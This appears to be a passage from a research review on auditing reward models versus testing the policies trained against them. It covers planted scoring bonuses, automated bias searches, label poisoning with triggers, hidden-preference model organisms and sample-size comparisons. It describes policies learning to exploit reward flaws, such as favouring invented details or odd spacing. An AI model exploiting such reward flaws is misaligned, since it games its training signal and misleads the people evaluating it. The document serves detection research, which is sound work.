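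A blind test wouldn't be hard to arrange, because Wang, Hao and colleagues have already trained policies that learned to exploit planted half-point bonuses. Someone who didn't know the bonuses could reconstruct the reward from each policy, list the features that earn the most points, and check whether the planted attribute is among them. Doing the same with policies trained without any bonus would show how often the list includes a feature that looks planted but isn't.

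## Whether testing the policy is more sensitive than auditing the reward model

A developer who still has the reward model can score any answer with it directly instead of inferring the reward from the policy. Testing the policy may still be useful, because training can turn a small scoring error into an obvious pattern in the policy's answers. One test is more sensitive than another if it detects smaller flaws for the same effort. The policy test is more sensitive when the rewarded attribute was fairly common before training, and the audit is more sensitive when the attribute was rare.

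### Searching a reward model for unknown biases

Matched pairs can measure a bias only after an auditor has thought of it. Wang and colleagues also automated the search for possible biases. Their search requires only submitting answers to the reward model and reading the scores, without access to the model's internals.

Wang and colleagues wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had a language model generate user prompts about each. Several open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model read the answers to a prompt and their scores, then proposed attributes that were more common in the high-scoring answers. They didn't tell this model that they were looking for biases, since it might then have listed the well-known ones. They grouped the roughly 256 proposals by meaning and kept one from each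 group.

The next stage is an evolutionary search. For each attribute, a language model rewrites answers into matched pairs, which the reward model scores and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model favors most and the judge favors least, generates variations on them, and repeats. At the end, language models from three companies rewrite answers to new prompts, so that one rewriter's quirks are less likely to be mistaken for a bias.

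Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on a final set of prompts. The finding that surprised them most was that the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this attribute in stages:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | Judge prefers the answer with it |
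|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which led the search to typography. The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so a search limited to attributes that raised the score would have abandoned this line of inquiry before reaching the bias.

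Another finding led to a much larger flaw. On questions about made-up events, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favors a short quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute of their own, specific invented details. These details raised scores by 2.52 points on average, enough to win 93% of otherwise even comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

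The choice of prompts affects what an audit can find. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting habits that the reward model favored. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the reward model also strongly favored lists. An auditor who used only the varied prompts would have missed that preference, which is much like a flaw triggered by a topic.

### Audits tested on planted flaws

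The 10 confirmed biases don't show how many the search missed. Wang and colleagues checked for misses with their planted bonuses, which rewarded section headers, lists, and opening words like "Sure". They also added random noise to the scores to represent everything else that affects them. The first stage of the search could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

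Its success depended heavily on how often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers, and was highest when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it. Each measurement rests on only 10 runs, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a true success rate of 72%. The test also covered only the proposal stage, not the later rounds or the final checks.

An audit that has to generate its own candidate attributes therefore has a base-rate problem, just as a policy test does. If no sampled answer names Norvane, nothing in the scores will point to the brand. Later rounds can reach attributes that the samples lack, as the spacing example shows, but it's hard to see which chain of variations would lead to one particular kettle brand.

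Hahm and colleagues tested matched pairs on a flaw they already knew about, the preference for the word "AI". A cutoff of 50% would have correctly classified all nine sets of scores. Five came from training on the flawed comparisons, including DPO's implicit reward, and four came from outside reward models.

Treating the keyword's spread under best-of-N sampling as proof of a bonus would have produced four false alarms. This is good evidence that matched pairs are better for finding the source of a habit, although it covers only one keyword and one family of training data.

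### Regression and internal activity

Other audits start from a list of suspected attributes. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted the scores with a regression:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\, t_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ estimates how many points the feature earns, and $\alpha_x$ accounts for anything that depends only on the prompt. They estimated $w_k$ for a small reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the model with its earlier version shows what this round of training changed, just as comparing a policy with its reference policy does in a policy-level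 test.

A regression uses the same scored answers for every feature, while matched pairs have to be rewritten for each one. But the regression gives weaker evidence because it controls only for listed features. If nobody lists brand names, a bonus for Norvane might end up in the error term or inflate the estimate for another feature that often appears with the brand.

Disagreement with annotators is also a poor measure of how flawed a reward model is. Revel and colleagues found that the trained reward model preferred the answer annotators had rejected in 26% of pairs. But on the pairs that both versions ranked against the annotators, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time, so many of those labels may have been doubtful.

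Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several known biases. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for length bias, they used math problems and compared wrong answers with both short and long correct answers. An older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized length enough to prefer concise wrong answers to longer correct ones. An auditor who looked only for a length bonus would have missed the newer models' length penalty.

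Fein and colleagues also looked for biases in the reward models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for answers with an attribute, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then removed that direction from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ for each new answer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

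Removing a bias's internal direction reduced the biases related to length and uncertainty and, for some models, to an answer's position in a list. It didn't work for sycophancy. The reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases on questions whose answers they could rank correctly without a hint. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't lower that rate without also weakening agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm. An auditor who looks for a flaw as a single internal direction may therefore find the length bias but miss sycophancy.

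*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that generated explanations for just 50 scored pairs of answers and identified six suspected biases. Training three reward models on data meant to counter such biases improved their results on two tests of reward-model bias. So the suspected biases seem at least partly real, but without planted flaws we can't tell what the explanations missed.

An audit can also use a policy to find answers that a fixed set lacks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model learns to write high-scoring answers, and a second learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During training, an answer counts as suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer and moves the internal activity in a direction unlike the usual difference between chosen and rejected answers. This method combines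 the two kinds of test, so its results can't show which is more sensitive.

### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

The main theoretical case for testing the policy is that an audit may not show whether a repair worked. Suppose an audit finds that longer answers score too high, and the developer estimates how many points length adds on the audit set and subtracts them. The estimated effect of length on that set is then zero by construction, so the repaired reward model will pass the audit regardless of how the repair affects a policy trained against it.

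Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the optimal policies before and after the repair. They look at the change in true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change $\Delta_j$ in the average of each other undesirable attribute $j$. A repair is a success if the true reward rises and the other attributes don't change, and a contaminated success if the true reward rises but other attributes change too. It is a bias substitution if other attributes change and the true reward doesn't rise, and an overcorrection if the true reward falls and the other attributes don't change.

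They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always tell these four outcomes apart, however it combines the original reward, the repaired reward, all the attributes and even the true reward.

The proof is a worked example. Let three numbers describe each answer, $y_1$ for length, $y_2$ for confidence and $y_3$ for quality. The true reward is $y_3$, and the flawed reward model gives $y_1+y_2+y_3$. The three attributes are independent on the audit set, so the repair subtracts $y_1$ and leaves $y_2+y_3$. The reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero, variances of 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a linear reward with weights $c$, the optimal policy is then also normal, with mean $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing $y_1$ from the reward changes the averages by

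$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

These changes depend on how length correlates with confidence and quality in the reference policy's answers. The audit set contains no information about that. With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give the four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
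|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The same thing could happen with kettles. Removing a bonus for length improves the trained policy if the reference policy's long answers are padded, but makes it worse if those answers are the careful ones.

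The term "substitution" fits this example badly, because confidence falls along with length instead of replacing it. Lamparth and colleagues count any increase or decrease in another undesirable attribute as substitution. The theorem doesn't depend on this choice, since changing that correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make confidence rise without changing anything on the audit set.

Their second theorem shows that a developer could identify the outcome if they also had answers from the optimal policies before and after the repair, and measured the true reward and the other undesirable attributes on those answers. This is nearly true by definition, because the same quantities define the outcomes. The theorem's practical value is that it specifies what to measure.

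### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume single-turn answers, a fixed $\beta$ and policies that reach the exact optimum. They also assume that rewards and attributes are bounded on the reference policy's answers, that no attribute equals a combination of the others on the audit set, and that each attribute can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption can fail in ordinary text, since a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

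The second theorem also requires someone to specify which attributes are undesirable and to measure the true reward of the policy's answers, which is hard in open-ended tasks. An attribute that nobody tracks can still change, so even a good result shows only that the tracked attributes didn't change.

The first theorem applies only if the audit answers come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ estimates what the optimal policy would do. But as $\beta$ falls, a few high-scoring answers dominate the estimate. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 370 unweighted ones at $\beta = 1$ and 18 at $\beta = 0.5$, and the estimate is useless at $\beta = 0.1$.

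An audit may still find a planted flaw. The reward model is the same in all four cases, and matched pairs would correctly measure its preference for length in each. But the audit can't establish how a repair will affect a policy. The theorem is an existence proof, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often real audits mislead.

### How published repairs were checked

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the same problem in a published repair by Huang and colleagues (2025), which subtracts a length trend estimated across many prompts. On a public set of prompts, the repair cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But after the repair, the four strongest reward models gave lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. This affects best-of-N sampling, which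 compares answers to the same prompt. With one reward model, the repair lowered best-of-N accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points.

A better audit could have caught this by computing the correlation separately for each prompt, which doesn't require a trained policy. The example therefore counts more against one audit statistic than against auditing in general. Lamparth and colleagues cite a result that is harder to dismiss. In Ivison and colleagues (2024), the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

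Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model biases and asked what their evidence could establish:

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rises for a policy, but other attributes are not fully tracked | 12 |
| Not enough evidence to identify the outcome | 13 |

None of the 30 could confirm a successful repair by the survey's standard, and none measured the policy's confidence, which rose in the survey paper's length-penalty experiment. The five failures include Fein and colleagues' method, even though Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers. That method still improved results for four of five reward models. The survey is strong evidence that researchers rarely check for displaced flaws, but it doesn't show that most repairs displace them.

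### What an audit can do before training

An auditor can test a reward model before anyone trains a policy against it. Measuring a suspected bias on 785 pairs requires rewriting the answers and computing 1,570 scores. Training a policy at the scale Baldo and colleagues used requires sampling and scoring 102,400 answers, about 65 times as many, and updating the policy's weights. Training a comparison policy as well doubles this work.

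An open-ended audit costs more. Wang and colleagues studied only one family of reward models because of the cost of the judge's verdicts. But a developer already planning to train a policy pays nothing extra for the first one, and an outsider who downloads a released policy pays nothing for its training.

An audit can also cover answers that no policy has yet produced. Lyu and colleagues could measure how often a judge accepted a single brace as a correct solution even though their untouched policy almost never wrote one. That measurement would still be useful if a developer later trained a different starting model against the same judge.

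This advantage can be large, as Rando and Tramèr's triggered flaw shows. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels is a tenth of what it takes to affect the policy, but an auditor who knew the trigger could detect the resulting drop in reward model accuracy with about 36 triggered comparisons from each of the clean and poisoned reward models.

### How many answers each test needs

A small constant bias allows a direct comparison of sample sizes. Let the bonus be $b = 0.1$ points, let the score differences between matched pairs have a standard deviation of $s = 1$, and let $\beta = 0.05$. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level. For the audit, the usual formula gives

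$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{b^2} \approx \frac{7.85}{0.01} = 785 \text{ pairs}$$

For the policy test, the auditor compares the attribute's rate $p$ under the reference policy with its rate $p^*$ under the trained policy. The number of answers needed from each is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p(1-p)+p^*(1-p^*)\big]}{(p^*-p)^2}$$

If the attribute is independent of the rest of the reward and training reaches the optimum, the bonus multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, about 7.4.

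| Base rate | Rate after training | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 37 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 166 |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 810 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.074% | 16,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.0074% | 160,000 |

At a 5% base rate, the policy test needs 74 answers, 37 from each model, while the audit needs 1,570 scored answers. An exact test would require somewhat more than 37 per model, but the policy test would still need far fewer answers than the audit. The two need the same number at a base rate of about 0.2%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, an auditor needs about 40,000 answers from the trained policy for a 95% chance of seeing the attribute at least once, and about 160,000 from each model to show that it became more common.

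The policy test is more sensitive here because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same bonus raises a 5% base rate to only 6%, and the policy test needs about 7,600 answers from each model. The audit still needs 785 pairs, because $\beta$ doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

Real policies don't always follow this formula, so measured rates are a useful check. If the score differences between matched pairs in Hahm and colleagues' main experiment were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.8, and fewer than 20 pairs would have been enough to detect the 0.61-point bias. Testing the policy that came to use the keyword in every answer could have been even quicker, requiring about seven answers from each model.

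The same calculation favors the audit for the two clean starting models. Detecting the rise from 10.0% to 21.4% would take about 156 answers from each model, and detecting the rise from 11.0% to 15.0% would take about 1,100. The comparison is rough because the reward models behind those policies may have had a smaller bias than 0.61 points. The rise to 100% was the quickest to detect, but it was also the most likely to mislead an auditor about its cause, since most of it probably came from the link between the keyword and quality.

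These sample sizes assume that the auditor already suspects the attribute. The policy figures also leave out the compute needed for training and the differences between training runs.

The policy test compares more favorably when the auditor has many attributes to check. With 256 candidates and a significance level of 5% divided by 256, the audit needs about 2,100 pairs for each attribute, or more than half a million in all, because a pair that isolates Norvane can't be used to test length. The policy test can check the same answers for every attribute. If each attribute had a base rate of 5%, about 98 answers from each model would be enough for all 256. Wang and colleagues avoid most of the audit's work by dropping weak candidates early, at the risk of dropping a real bias.

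### Which test suits which flaw

The theory and the experiments together suggest a rough division:

| Flaw | More sensitive test | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias, common attribute | Policy test | Long training with a small β |
| Constant bias, rare attribute | Audit | The auditor suspects the attribute, or the search proposes it |
| Triggered flaw, suspected trigger | Audit | The auditor adds the trigger to the prompts |
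| Triggered flaw, unknown trigger | Neither | An ordinary phrase or topic may still emerge when the auditor groups prompts |
| Flaw displaced by a repair | Policy test | The auditor tracks more than the repaired attribute |

The evidence is strongest for a suspected trigger and for displaced flaws, where researchers have measured both the reward model and the policies. The claims in the first two rows are based mostly on the sample-size calculation.

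When the trigger is unknown, one advantage of testing the policy is that several methods can search its weights for a trigger string. These methods can fail if the trigger is a subject rather than a string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an analogous case with instruction-tuned models, which were trained on examples rather than against a reward model. A method that reconstructs triggers flagged two models with explicit trigger strings, with detection scores of 0.86 and 1.00, but flagged none of 18 models poisoned to insert a particular name when performing one kind of task. The median score for those 18 was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models.

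A policy that promotes Norvane in every answer about kettles would resemble those 18 models. An auditor would do better to sort ordinary prompts by subject and compare the answers within each group. Sorting by subject also works when auditing a reward model, as the preference for lists in how-to guides shows.

### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have planted a flaw in a reward model and then compared testing the policy with auditing the reward model, using equal resources for each. Hahm and colleagues come closest by measuring the same keyword bias in reward models and policies, but they knew the keyword throughout and didn't give the two tests equal resources.

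A fair comparison would start with one ordinary reward model and many altered copies. Some copies would have one planted flaw each, and the others would have none. The flaws would differ in size, base rate and whether they need a trigger. Researchers would train policies against every copy, using at least two starting models and several random seeds. Some auditors would get only a reward model, others only a policy and its reference policy, and none would know which copies had flaws.

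A comparison at equal cost can include or exclude the cost of training the policy, and the study should report results for both. Including it suits a developer deciding whether to train a policy just for an audit. Excluding it suits an outsider or a developer who has already trained the policy. In both cases, the budget should cover computing, calls to other language models and the auditors' time.

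Each auditor would submit a written rule giving the attribute, the direction of the bias and any trigger. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar grading scheme for language models with planted biases, in which a language model scores an auditing agent's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true bias. Such a judge might score vague rules too generously, so the researchers could also use each rule to predict how small edits would change the reward model's scores on new answers.

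The planted flaws should cover several subjects, because results for one may not carry over to another. In *How to train your model organism*, agents found race biases most easily and age biases least easily. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with race but made results worse for age. On one model with an age bias, every agent that could only ask ordinary questions scored between 3.00 and 3.33, while every agent that could also steer the model's internal activity scored 1.00.

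The copies without planted flaws would show how often each test raises a false alarm. *Distill to Detect* (2026) shows why this matters for policy tests. About 25% of its open-ended audit sessions on two models with hidden preferences reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If an auditor ran 10 independent sessions and believed any positive result, this error alone would cause a false alarm 94% of the time. *Distill to Detect* counts how many sessions reach the same conclusion. That guards against chance findings but not against a recurring mistake, so the proposed study would still need the copies without planted flaws. It should also count findings of natural flaws separately from false alarms.

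Policy auditors should also receive checkpoints from throughout training. Wang, Hao and colleagues had an agent look for the step at which a policy began to exploit a planted bonus. It succeeded in three cases by sampling many checkpoints, finding two between which the behavior became more common, and narrowing the interval. In a fourth case, it looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can show that something changed but not when. The successful cases mostly involved particular words or templates, so the study should include subtler attributes such as tone.

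The number of flaws matters more than the number of answers per flaw. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a test that finds 70% of flaws from one that finds 40%, the researchers would need about 40 flaws for each test. With two starting models and three seeds, they would have to train 240 policies, not counting the clean copies. Best-of-N sampling could replace training in a first version that uses less compute, but it would disadvantage the policy test on rare attributes.
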